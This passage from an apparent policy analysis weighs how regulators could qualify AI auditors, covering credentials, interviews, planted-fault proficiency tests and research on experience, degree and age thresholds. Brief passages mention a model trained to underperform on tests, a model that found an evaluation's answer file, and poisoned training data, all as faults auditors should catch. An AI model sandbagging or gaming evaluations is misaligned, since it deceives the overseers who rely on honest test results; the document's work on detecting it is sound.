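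Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with additional specialists for subjects such as chemical or biological weapons. A large professional services firm could lead an audit and hire specialist evaluators as subcontractors, using "flow-down" agreements that pass its obligations to them.

When an audit involves subcontractors or a consortium, one lead auditor still answers for all of it, because two competent specialists can miss a risk that falls outside both their areas. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that hires a security firm separately. The security firm may look for ways to steal a model, and the AI evaluators may look at how the model behaves, while nobody checks whether an outsider could poison the training data. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to have the security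 findings even when another firm holds the security contract.

Team requirements are also easier to game than individual ones. An auditor can list a famous virologist in its application and then send someone else, or have her work only two hours on a six-week audit. A rule can address this by requiring the auditor to name the person responsible for each function, state how much time that person will spend, and get approval for any replacement.

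A lead might also sign off on work it does not understand. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead could act as a "front" for a subcontractor that does all the real work. They suggest that leads sign their findings, citing evidence from financial auditing that a signature requirement improves results. A regulator could also ask the lead to explain, without the specialist present, how one of the specialist's findings might be wrong. Because a lead may not understand the work it signs, some requirements should still apply to individuals. Each specialist should be qualified in the assigned function, and the lead should be able to question all of them.

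### What existing credentials test

A credential is the easiest evidence for a regulator to check, and several organisations now sell one for AI auditing or governance. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certification. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* outlines a 90-question exam weighted 33% to AI governance and risk, 46% to AI operations and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. The outline includes testing techniques and AI-specific threats but does not mention evaluating frontier models. In the outline, "alignment" refers to fit with business objectives, company policies or IT architecture.

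To sit the exam for ISACA's AAIA certification, an applicant must already hold a recognised audit or accounting credential. *How to get AAIA certified* lists ISACA's own qualification for IT auditors and several others, which count only if the holder's work focuses on IT audit or advice. ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* announced the addition of six accountancy qualifications to the original three credentials. A researcher who has spent years designing tests for deception could not sit the exam without first qualifying as an auditor or accountant.

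ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, has no such barrier. Under its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023), candidates for the certified auditor title take a foundation course and at least one specialist course. They must score 70% on the quizzes and then pass a supervised, closed-book exam. The specialist courses cover data protection law, a code on children's data, disability inclusion, New York City's bias-audit law and the EU AI Act. The manual requires neither a degree nor an apprenticeship, though ForHumanity thought it might add them as the field developed.

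The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. IAPP's *AIGP candidate handbook* (2024) describes an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions, about 30% of them tied to case studies. IAPP sets no prerequisites. The *AIGP Exam Preparation Guide* from InfosecTrain, a training company, lists the exam's four current domains as AI foundations, laws and frameworks, governance of development, and oversight after deployment.

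These credentials could count towards the governance and audit-method rows of the table. They are poor evidence for the other four rows, because none of their published topics centres on frontier model evaluation and a candidate can pass a multiple-choice exam without having run an evaluation. If a regulator made one of them compulsory, it would admit people who cannot test a model, and requiring the AAIA would also exclude some people who are able to do so.

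Published work gives better evidence of technical skill, especially if the applicant has released the code and logs. But a reader cannot tell from a paper with 30 authors who designed the experiment, and auditors cannot publish much of their most relevant work because it is confidential. References can supply some of the missing information, but a former auditee has a reason to praise an undemanding auditor. A more useful reference comes from another evaluator who worked on the same project and answers specific questions about who did what.

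### How well interviews and work samples predict performance

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against a scale prepared in advance. An applicant to be a lead auditor might have to describe a time when a result turned out to be wrong shortly before publication, and what happened next. A work sample goes further by having the applicant do part of the job. The network's guidance makes a work sample easy to design. The examiner could provide logs from an evaluation in which someone tuned the prompts on the final questions, never checked the AI judge against human grades, and missed that a model had found the answer file. The applicant would then have two hours to write a memo on how far to trust the score.

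Researchers use a validity coefficient to measure how well such methods work. It is the correlation between people's scores on the method and their job performance. A coefficient of 0 means the scores are useless for prediction, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of earlier studies and provides the best-known recent estimates. The table compares these with the estimates Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. In about one setting in ten, the true validity would fall below the figure in the fourth column.

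| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end of the range | Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 63% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 56% |

The last column uses the 2022 estimates to show how often each method would identify the better performer of two randomly picked applicants, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Even the best method here is often wrong, although a combination can do better. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of .61 for six common measures used together, including a structured interview. Years of experience, which the next section covers, had a validity of only .07.

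The estimates fell mainly because earlier work had adjusted them upwards too much. Researchers make this adjustment because people whom an employer has already selected on a test tend to have similar scores, which makes the test look less predictive than it would be among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues found that the earlier work had taken large adjustments from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing staff, which made up about 80% of the studies and usually need only a small adjustment.

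Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading". Sackett and colleagues adjusted the figures for some methods and not for others, so a gap between two methods may reflect the adjustment instead of a real difference. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of the criticisms are unrelated to the principle their critics attack. Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), a trade-press account, reports a lower estimate for interviews, from a meta-analysis by Wingate and colleagues of more than 30,000 people. It found that interviews explain 9% of the variance in job performance, equivalent to a coefficient of about .30.

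It is uncertain whether structured interviews are better than work samples, but a regulator doesn't need to settle this, because the 1998 and 2022 estimates both place the two methods well above an unstructured conversation. Design quality also matters. The range for structured interviews is .18 to .66, and Sackett and colleagues suspect that some of the spread comes from employers who take shortcuts. A rule-maker should also consider that work samples produce a larger average gap between white and Black candidates' scores, at 0.67 standard deviations compared with 0.23 for structured interviews.

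All of these figures come from ordinary jobs, where success is measured by overall performance, often using someone's rating. An AI auditor might earn excellent ratings from managers because clients enjoy working with her. The public needs to know whether she finds problems, and testing that requires an examiner who already knows what the problems are.

### Tests with planted faults

In a proficiency test, several audit teams examine the same system, and the organiser knows which faults it contains. Medical laboratories do something similar when they analyse identical samples and compare results. For AI, the organiser could invent a developer and supply an openly available model, evaluation logs, security settings and minutes of meetings. The planted faults might include a model trained to underperform on one kind of test, a former contractor whose access still works, and a release approval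 that predates the safety results. Each team would get the same time and access.

Suppose an organiser plants ten faults and an auditor finds seven of them, but also reports three problems that weren't planted. The auditor's detection rate is 70%, and 70% of its findings are correct if those three are false alarms. Before counting them against the auditor, the organiser should check that they aren't real faults introduced by accident.

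Ten faults are too few to measure an auditor's skill with any precision. If each fault is an independent trial and an auditor finds seven, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 35% to 93%. With a pass mark of seven, an auditor with a true rate of 50% would pass about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would fail about 12% of the time. Rankings are even less reliable, since two auditors with the same true rate of 80% would finish at least two faults apart in about 40% of tests.

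With 70 of 100 faults found, the interval would narrow to about 60 to 79%. The result would still apply only to the kind of fault the organiser thought to plant, and real faults may be harder to spot.

The organiser can't interpret the three false alarms without also counting the items that were sound. If the auditor checked 100 items and 90 were sound, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound ones. If it checked 30 items and 20 were sound, it wrongly flagged 15%. The proportion of correct findings would also change in a real audit. At the 3% rate, an auditor that checked 100 items at a company with two faults would expect to find one or two of them and raise about three false alarms, so most of its findings would be wrong. This is a good reason to let the auditee correct factual errors before publication.

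A total score can hide the most useful information, which is what kinds of faults the team missed and how serious they were. If all three missed faults were in information security, the team probably needs a security specialist. If one of them would have let a thief copy the model, missing it matters more than finding several minor faults. But ten faults spread over six functions leave only one or two for each, so a single small test is not enough to certify a team in each function. A regulator could start by using such tests to find gaps in a team, combine the results over several rounds, and set a pass mark only after testing each function with enough faults. It would also need new faults for every round, because auditors who have seen the old ones will know where to look.

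## How well experience, degree and age thresholds predict good work

Proficiency tests take a long time to develop and are expensive to repeat. California's agency could avoid them by adding one line to its criteria, such as a requirement that every lead auditor have five years' experience. This would be a hard cut-off, a fixed minimum or maximum that excludes an applicant whatever else they can show.

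There is a good case for an experience threshold. An official can check five years' employment against a CV in a few minutes, and applicants know before they apply whether they qualify. A threshold is also much harder to abuse than a criterion such as "sound judgement", which an official could use to keep out an auditor the industry dislikes or to let in a friend's firm. However, someone still has to decide which jobs count as relevant.

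A cut-off may be most useful where nobody can observe skill directly. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) sets out the economic theory. Buyers can't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one, because both may end in the same clean report. They therefore have little reason to pay extra for quality, so a minimum level of training may stop standards from sinking. If able people find a demanding course easier, finishing it may also signal ability, even if the course teaches little of use.

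Barrios contrasts this with Milton Friedman's view that professions use entry requirements to limit competition and raise their own incomes. Both theories predict that a new requirement will reduce the number of entrants, but they differ on whether those who still enter are better.

### Years of experience

*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 independent samples of workers to study the experience people had gained before joining their employer, which is the kind a regulator would see on an application. This experience had a correlation of .06 with later job performance (44 samples, 11,785 people), .11 with performance in training, and zero with turnover.

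With a correlation of .06 between experience and performance, the more experienced of two randomly picked workers would be the better performer about 52% of the time, compared with 64% for the higher scorer in a structured interview. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation only to .07. If a regulator used a measure that weak to admit the more experienced half of its applicants, it would reject about 48% of the better performers, compared with 50% if it drew lots.

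The figure also varies between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten the true figure is below −.07, meaning that more experienced workers did slightly worse.

Older research found experience to be a better predictor of good work. In a post on the London School of Economics blog LSE Business Review, Van Iddekinge and his co-authors explain that those studies typically measured how long people had been in their current job. Someone with six years in a post has learned that employer's systems, and some of the weaker performers who started at the same time may have left. Neither advantage applies to a new applicant. They add that a count of years doesn't show how well the person did the work, and that jobs with the same title can differ greatly between organisations.

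This is strong evidence against ranking auditors by length of service, but weaker evidence against setting a low minimum for experience. Employers had already hired everyone in these samples, so the data include few people who were unfit for the job. A single correlation also averages over the whole range of experience, so it could be close to zero even if the first year of running evaluations teaches a lot and the tenth very little.

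In one of the exceptions that Van Iddekinge and colleagues report, based on a small subset of studies, experience predicted performance somewhat better when workers had just started a new job. External auditors are new to almost every organization they audit, so experience may matter more for them than for staff who have had a year to settle in.

### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The following year, the US Congress passed a law that effectively requires airline first officers, who are second in command, to have 1,500 hours of flight time. The requirement took effect in 2013. Some applicants need fewer hours, including military pilots, who need 750, and graduates of approved aviation degrees, who need 1,000, so the rule lets some kinds of training replace flight time.

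The crash was an odd basis for the 1,500-hour minimum. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, reports that the first officer had 2,244 hours at the time. She had fewer than 1,500 when Colgan hired her in January 2008, so the rule would have delayed her hiring, but it would not have kept her off that flight if she had gained the same hours elsewhere. Federal investigators said the probable cause was the captain's "inappropriate response" to a stall warning.

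The pilots' union, ALPA, credits the threshold with a large effect on safety, as the title of its *How the 1500 Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (2026) suggests. But working pilots benefit when fewer people can enter the profession. The same law also led to new rules on fatigue and stall training, so a comparison of safety before and after 2013 can't separate their effects from the threshold's.

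The American Action Forum, a think tank sceptical of the rule, quotes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as having found "little relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and airplane accidents". The Air Current, a trade publication, says there will probably never be much evidence linking flight hours to accidents, because flight experience varies so widely. Fatal airline accidents are also very rare, so a study can easily miss a real effect. The lack of a visible link is therefore only weak evidence that hours don't matter.

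*Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement in a Cohort of Professional Pilots* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2003) followed 3,306 commuter and air-taxi pilots for about ten years, during which they had 66 crashes. After adjustment for age, pilots who began the study with 5,000 to 9,999 flight hours had a 57% lower crash risk than those with fewer than 5,000. The plausible range was wide, from 13% to 79%, and the benefit levelled off after 10,000 hours.

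This is some of the better evidence that experience protects people, but it doesn't support the 1,500-hour figure, because all the pilots were at least 45 at the start and the comparison was at 5,000 hours. The Flight Safety Foundation describes another study, in which researchers observed crews in flight and used 1,500 hours to separate low-hour from high-hour first officers. They chose that figure because airlines use it, and noted that there was "little or no scientific evidence" behind it.

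### A fifth year of study for accountants

Education thresholds offer a better natural experiment. American states used to require 120 credit hours of college, about four years, for a certified public accountant (CPA) licence. Starting with Florida in 1983, they raised this to 150 hours, about five years. Because states adopted the rule at different times, researchers can compare changes in states that had adopted it with changes over the same period in states that had not yet.

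Barrios used exam records from 1984 to 2004, broken down by university. The rule reduced the number of first-time CPA exam candidates by about 15%. Numbers had risen by 21% the year before the rule began, as candidates rushed to take the exam, so he modeled that year separately.

Barrios also found that the number of candidates who failed all four parts of the exam in one sitting fell by 14%, while the number who passed all four in one sitting fell by 10%. Deterring the first group did little for the profession, because they would have failed without the rule too, but most of the second group would have become accountants. The difference between the two declines was not statistically significant, so the extra year seems to have deterred strong and weak candidates about equally. Barrios suggests that able people give up more by spending a year without pay, because they have better alternatives.

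Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, used licence records to study who became a CPA. They estimated each accountant's race from their name, which introduces some error. The number of new Black and Hispanic CPAs fell by 26%, compared with 14% for white and Asian CPAs. Comparing the groups within the same state and year, they found that the fall was 13% larger for Black and Hispanic entrants.

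Money seems to explain much of this gap. The declines were concentrated in states that offered the least financial aid, and after the change more of the new CPAs came from universities whose students had well-off parents. The Amsterdam Business School's *The hidden cost of professional licensing* reports the researchers' estimate that the rule led to 1,390 fewer minority CPAs over ten years.

A third study separates the subject of the extra courses from their number. Le and Shah (2026), in *Occupation-Specific Education Requirements and Occupational Silos*, compared states that required more accounting courses with states that let candidates study almost anything. Between them, the three studies looked for better accountants in several places:

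| Measure of quality | Study | Result with the higher requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Time to promotion or partnership; time spent at each firm | Barrios | No significant difference |
| Staying in public accounting | Barrios | No significant difference |
| Writing in online résumés | Barrios | Slightly shorter job descriptions, equally complex |
| Passing the CPA exam | Sutherland and colleagues | Fewer people passed at the first attempt; more passed at a later one |
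| Disciplinary record | Sutherland and colleagues | No difference in minor or serious violations |
| Employers' preferences in job advertisements | Sutherland and colleagues | No added demand for the extra year |
| Misconduct cases and exam performance | Le and Shah | No significant change |
| Promotion to senior positions | Le and Shah | If anything, more likely |

None of these measures directly shows whether an accountant catches false accounts. Promotion depends on pleasing a firm as well as on good auditing, and only about 0.5% of CPAs face discipline during their careers, so a modest improvement in conduct would be hard to detect. Barrios used résumés from 17,592 CPAs in 11 states, a sample planned to detect changes of roughly 10% to 25% in an outcome, so he could have missed a real improvement of 5%.

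The rule was also a poor test of useful training, because most states did not require the extra credits to be in accounting. Le and Shah found that requiring more accounting courses did not reduce misconduct either, which partly answers this objection. CPAs who had to take more of these courses moved into other kinds of work less often and earned less on average, by 2% to 5% for a typical difference between states' requirements. Similar effects could be a serious problem for AI auditing, which needs to attract virologists, security engineers and machine-learning researchers who may want to return to their own fields.

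There is some evidence that the licence was useful as a signal. Sutherland and colleagues found that the rule increased minority CPAs' time in the profession by five months more than other CPAs', which would make sense if the harder licence had helped them convince employers. But this effect was small and less robust than the fall in entry.

Most states have since loosened the 150-hour rule. Ohio passed the first such law in January 2025, and about 42 states and Puerto Rico had made the change by 10 June 2026, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025), which is kept up to date. Hagy's *States overhaul 150-hour rule* (2026) described the overhaul as nearly finished by the end of June. Missouri's new licensing route took effect on 28 August (Hagy, 2026, *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*).

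The details vary, but the change usually gives candidates a choice. Since 1 August 2026, Texas applicants with a bachelor's degree have been able to qualify with either 150 credit hours and one year of work or 120 hours and two years, under the State Board of Public Accountancy's *New Pathway for CPA Exam and Certification*. Minnesota goes further and will end the 150-hour rule after 30 June 2030, according to Accounting Today's *The 150-hour revolution in accounting*.

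States made these changes mainly because they were short of accountants, so the reforms don't show that legislators had found the old rule useless. The reforms also replace one threshold, a fifth year of study, with another, a second year of work. The research on experience gives little reason to think the new threshold is a better screen, although the new accountants will at least spend the extra year in the job they are licensed to do. Both routes still require the exam, and it is too early to tell whether people who take the shorter route do worse work.

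Some graduates still see value in the longer route. Alexa Keating, who completed 150 hours at the University of Richmond and mostly supports the change, told CFO Dive that the old requirement was "almost like a test of will". A regulator applying this signalling argument to AI auditors would have to ask why candidates should show their determination by paying for another year of study instead of by completing a difficult piece of evaluation work.

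### Age

Researchers who study age have to separate its effects from those of other factors that change with it. A 62-year-old doctor usually has more experience than a 35-year-old, but she also trained longer ago and may see fewer patients. If her patients do worse, any of these differences could be the cause, and each would call for a different rule.

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) covers 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or older, treated by 18,854 physicians. All the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The physicians were hospitalists, who mostly work in shifts and treat whoever arrives, so younger and older doctors in the same hospital should see similar patients.

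After adjustment for differences between patients, physicians and hospitals, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days of admission if their physician was under 40. The figure was 11.1% for physicians in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or over. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is about one extra death for every 77 patients. Readmission rates did not differ by physician age.

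Among physicians who treated many patients, however, age was not linked to patient deaths. This suggests an age limit would be a poor tool even in medicine, because it would remove busy older doctors whose patients do as well as those of busy younger doctors. Regular practice may keep skills current, or doctors whose skills are declining may cut their hours. The study was observational, so it can't show which explanation is right.

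Pilots show a similar pattern. In the study by Li and colleagues, crash risk stayed fairly stable as pilots went from their late forties to their late fifties. This result should be treated with caution, because professional pilots have to pass regular medical examinations, and those whose health had declined may already have stopped flying. The examinations are also an example of a regulator testing people directly instead of relying on their age.

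Age limits also make their own effects hard to study. The FAA barred airline pilots from flying after they turned 60 until Congress raised the limit to 65 in 2007. The FAA's *Pilot Age & Accident Rates Report 3*, which covers 1988 to 1997, divides accidents by estimated hours flown. This is fairer than counting accidents per pilot, because pilots of different ages may fly different amounts. But few pilots aged 60 to 63 could have been flying for large airlines at the time, so comparing them with younger pilots would also mean comparing different kinds of flying.

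All this research concerns older professionals, but a rule for AI auditors might well set a minimum age. The evidence doesn't support one. Patients of the youngest group of physicians had the lowest death rate, although those physicians had all finished medical school and supervised hospital training. If a minimum age seems to work in some profession, it may be because people of that age have completed the training, which a regulator can check directly.

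### Judgement under pressure

Supporters of thresholds can reply that these studies mostly don't measure whether auditors stand by sound findings under pressure. A 26-year-old may run an excellent evaluation and then back down when the developer's senior staff question her findings the night before a release. Someone who has been through several such arguments may be better at telling a valid correction from pressure, and may have a strong enough reputation to survive losing the client.

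There is some evidence for this in aviation. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, compared low-hour and more experienced pilots at three airlines. The two groups differed in leadership and situation awareness at all three. They differed much less in technical skills. Normal landings differed significantly at two airlines, and no other required manoeuvre or technical measure did so at more than one.

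So experience may well do more for judgement than for technique, as the reply supposes. But the ATSB did not regard the differences as a concern for the industry, and thought focused training could narrow them. At one airline, the gap for pilots who had joined as cadets had shrunk after five years. Leading a crew also differs from resisting a client, because a captain and first officer both want the plane to land safely, whereas an auditee may want the auditor to leave something out.

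The Air Current suggests that the 1,500-hour rule may have made flying safer indirectly, by giving pilots more power to push back. If so, the cause could be scarcity rather than experience, because airlines can't easily replace pilots when few people qualify. AI evaluators would still depend on developers for access to models even if fewer people qualified.

The research most relevant to AI auditors is on the partners who lead financial audits, and its findings are mixed. *The Effect of Audit Experience on Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (Cahan and Sun, 2015) found that more experienced Chinese auditors charged more and that their clients' accounts had fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The same pattern could also arise if better clients choose more experienced auditors.

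Sundgren and Svanström (2014), in *Auditor-in-Charge Characteristics and Going-Concern Reporting*, looked at Swedish companies that went bankrupt and asked whether the auditor had warned beforehand that the company might not survive. Clients dislike these warnings, so issuing one is a fair test of an auditor's willingness to deliver bad news. Older auditors and auditors with many clients were less likely to have issued one. The older auditors may have had closer relationships with the companies or less to lose from a mistake late in their careers.

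The reply therefore justifies the requirement only for lead auditors, who need this judgement because they negotiate with the company and sign the conclusion. Specialists who test models under their supervision need it less. A regulator can also test for the judgement directly, since someone could work for ten years without a client contesting a finding. In a structured interview, it could ask each prospective lead to describe a finding that a client had tried to change, how the lead responded and who could confirm the account.

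### What carries over to AI auditing

The Californian, White House and European terms set no fixed age or experience threshold that researchers could study, and no study has linked AI auditors' backgrounds to the quality of their audits. The evidence above comes from other kinds of work, and some of it applies to AI auditing better than the rest.

The most useful lesson from accounting is that when applicants already have to pass a good test, an additional requirement mostly keeps out people who would have failed anyway and people who would have passed. This should hold in any field with a good test. If California's agency scored a [work sample](#) for every function, adding a five-year rule would do little except burden applicants. If it had no reliable test, the case for some minimum requirement would be stronger, and tests for AI auditors are still at an early stage.

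Years of experience should also be only weakly linked to performance among AI auditors, because a count of years doesn't measure the quality of the work in any profession. The size of the link may differ, because most people in the meta-analysis worked in established jobs where supervisors could judge them, while AI auditors often examine problems that nobody has examined before.

The findings on age transfer least well to AI auditing. Hospital medicine and commuter flying have little in common with model evaluation, and a decline that appears at 60 would affect few people in such a young field. The finding about caseload is more promising because it suggests asking what an applicant has done recently, which matters in a field where methods can change within months. The international network's guidance for evaluators, for example, dates only from July 2026. Someone who tested AI systems from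 2019 to 2024 and then stopped would meet a five-year experience requirement, while someone who had run frontier evaluations every month since early 2024 would not.

In late 2026, only people who had begun by late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, could meet a five-year minimum in frontier model evaluation. A regulator would probably have to count years in neighbouring fields such as security or financial audit, and then decide how much a year in each should count. That would remove much of the simplicity that makes a cut-off attractive.

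A rule can also impose a threshold indirectly, by requiring a credential that has one. ISACA's qualification for IT auditors, which is one way to become eligible for its AI audit exam, normally requires five years' relevant work, although education can replace some of it. A regulator that made the AI credential compulsory would therefore apply that experience requirement to many applicants, perhaps without having considered whether it wanted to.

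Regulators could collect the missing evidence by having the organisers of proficiency tests record auditors' years of experience, degrees and most recent evaluation work alongside their scores. A study of about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of .30 between experience and performance. Detecting a correlation as small as .07 would require about 1,600 people, probably more than the field can supply.

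## Whom a threshold excludes

A rule that required ten years' experience in frontier model evaluation would currently exclude everyone who does the work. METR began as a project inside another non-profit in 2022, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute both started in 2023. As of December 2026, nobody can have spent much more than four years at any of them, and METR's first evaluators won't reach ten years until 2032. An applicant with ten years' experience would have had to start by December 2016, before researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

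Related kinds of AI evaluation are young too. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that their Princeton group has worked on evaluating AI agents for about three years. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that an association for algorithmic auditors was launching and that there were "only a handful of reputable AI auditing firms".

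A regulator that required ten years of experience would have to count work in older fields, and its choice of fields would largely decide who qualifies. The table shows how a ten-year minimum would apply to four invented applicants in December 2026.

| Invented applicant | Only frontier evaluation counts | Security and machine learning also count | Financial audit counts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
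| Evaluator since 2022, hired straight from a physics degree | 4 years: fails | 4 years: fails | 4 years: fails |
| Machine-learning researcher since 2015, evaluator since 2023 | 3 years: fails | 11 years: passes | 11 years: passes |
| Security tester since 2014, no work on AI | 0 years: fails | 12 years: passes | 12 years: passes |
| Financial auditor since 2008, took an AI course last year | 0 years: fails | 0 years: fails | 18 years: passes |

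The only applicant who fails under every definition is the one with the longest record in frontier evaluation.

There are still good reasons to count some experience in related fields. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-hunting company Bugcrowd, argued at a workshop that finding flaws in AI systems is very similar to finding them in other software. Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026) describes a recruiter in India who looked for people to assess companies' uses of AI and found that privacy and risk experience carried over well. But Ellis was talking about security flaws, and the recruiter was filling a governance role. A regulator should therefore count related experience only towards the matching part of the audit, so that 18 years of financial audit helps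 someone qualify to review governance but not to test a model for deception.

### An invented example

In this invented example, 100 people apply to be auditors and 40 of them can do the work. An experience threshold passes 50% of the able applicants and 40% of the rest. A work sample passes 80% of the able applicants and 20% of the rest.

| Screen | Able applicants who pass (of 40) | Others who pass (of 60) | Total who pass | Able share of those who pass |
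|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Threshold | 20 | 24 | 44 | 45% |
| Work sample | 32 | 12 | 44 | 73% |
| Both | 16 | About 5 | About 21 | 77% |

The threshold excludes 20 able applicants and only slightly improves the mix of people admitted. To outsiders, it looks as demanding as the work sample because both admit the same number of people.

The last row is based on the assumption that, within each group, people who meet the threshold do no better or worse in the work sample than people who don't. In that case, adding the threshold to the work sample raises the share of auditors who are able by four percentage points but halves the number of able auditors. That might be worthwhile if hundreds of able people were waiting for work, but it would not be in a field of a few dozen organisations.

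To run this check on a real proposal, a regulator needs to know the share of able people who would meet the threshold and the share of everyone else who would. It could estimate both by giving the work sample to a trial group, including people who don't meet the threshold, and comparing the results. If the two shares are about equal, the threshold does not help identify able people.

The invented work sample is more accurate than most real tests. Suppose instead that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and that the same 44 places go to the highest scorers. With a correlation of 0.4 between score and performance, about 24 of the 44 people chosen would be able (54%). With a correlation of 0.06, 18 or 19 would be able (42%), compared with 17 or 18 if the regulator chose at random.

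### The average gain from a selection method

A standard formula gives the improvement in average performance from choosing the highest scorers on some measure instead of choosing at random:

average gain = r × φ(z) / p

- r is the correlation between the measure and job performance.
- p is the share of applicants selected.
- z is the cut-off score that leaves a share p of applicants above it, in standard deviations from the average score.
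- φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, which equals e^(−z²/2) / √(2π).

The formula gives a result in standard deviations of job performance. People who pass the cut-off average φ(z)/p standard deviations above the mean on the measure, and only a fraction r of that advantage carries over to the job.

If the regulator selects half the applicants, p is 0.5, z is 0 and φ(z) is 0.399, so φ(z)/p is about 0.80. Selecting on years of experience, for which the research covered earlier found an r of about 0.06, improves average performance by 0.06 × 0.80, or about 0.05 standard deviations. That moves the average selected person from the 50th percentile of all applicants to about the 52nd. A good structured interview or knowledge test, with an r of about 0.4, improves performance by 0.32 standard deviations, which moves the average selected person to about the 63rd percentile.

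A stricter threshold doesn't make up for a weak measure. If the regulator took only the most experienced tenth of applicants, φ(z)/p would rise to 1.75, but the gain would be only 0.11 standard deviations. Taking the half who did best in the interview would give three times that gain and leave five times as many auditors.

The formula assumes that each extra year of experience adds the same amount to expected performance, so it may understate the benefit of a low minimum if auditors learn the most in their early years.

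### Who would be left out

There is no census of frontier AI auditors. The nearest thing is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023), which catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that did algorithmic audits or closely related work. Algorithmic auditing is a wider field that includes checking hiring software for bias, so only some of those listed would know how to test a frontier model.

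Demand for auditors could soon exceed supply. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Each developer would need about four audits or evaluations a year, so six developers would need about 24. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many people realise.

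A threshold would most obviously exclude graduate students and recent graduates, some of whom are already authorities in the field. Anka Reuel, whom NPR quotes on the limits of current evaluations, is a PhD candidate at Stanford. Deborah Raji was a PhD candidate at Berkeley when she spoke at the 2024 workshop about her experience as an auditor, and she co-wrote the field scan that produced the list of 438 names. A rule that required a finished doctorate, or five years' work after one, would have excluded both.

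People early in their careers also have few ways to gain the required years of experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only four (6%) had a junior title or asked for no more than two years' experience, while 46% had senior titles. The snapshot is one person's small project and covers only jobs advertised on a single day, but four openings is few for a profession that might require every newcomer to have held such a job.

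A self-taught security researcher who has spent eight years finding flaws for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting them, may have no degree and no employer to confirm how long they have worked. The flaws they found are better evidence of skill than an employer's letter, but a form that asks for job titles has no place to list them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, as an outside evaluator. Carmack left university without a degree, so a degree requirement would exclude him before anyone assessed his suitability.

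Career changers may have decades of experience that the rule doesn't count. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, also teaches astrophysics at the University of Iowa, according to Semafor. In *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety What Happens Next*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone with more than 20 years in public health says several people told them that former government staff are too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work. This is one person's account, but it illustrates the risk of letting officials or existing auditors decide informally which past jobs are relevant.

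For people outside the United States and Europe, the difficulty is partly geographical. METR is in Berkeley, and Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute are in London, so a capable engineer in Nairobi or Bengaluru might have to emigrate to gain qualifying experience. Foreign degrees and references also take longer to verify, so a busy official may prefer local applicants. This could cause diplomatic as well as staffing problems, since nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

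A maximum age would exclude some of the specialists who are hardest to replace. A 68-year-old virologist who still runs a laboratory may be one of very few people who can tell whether a model's answer would work in practice. Combined with a long experience requirement, a maximum age would also leave people who entered the field late with little time to work as auditors. For example, if auditors needed ten years of experience and had to be under 65, someone who retrained at 52 could qualify at 62 and would be excluded three years later.

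Strict experience requirements could also make auditors less independent. Most people with long experience of frontier models gained it at the developers or at a few evaluation groups, and Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already see those groups as too close to the developers. Each additional year of required experience gives these insiders a larger share of auditing positions. Rules on shareholdings exclude some of the same people, so the two kinds of rule together could leave almost nobody eligible.

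### The case for recruiting from universities

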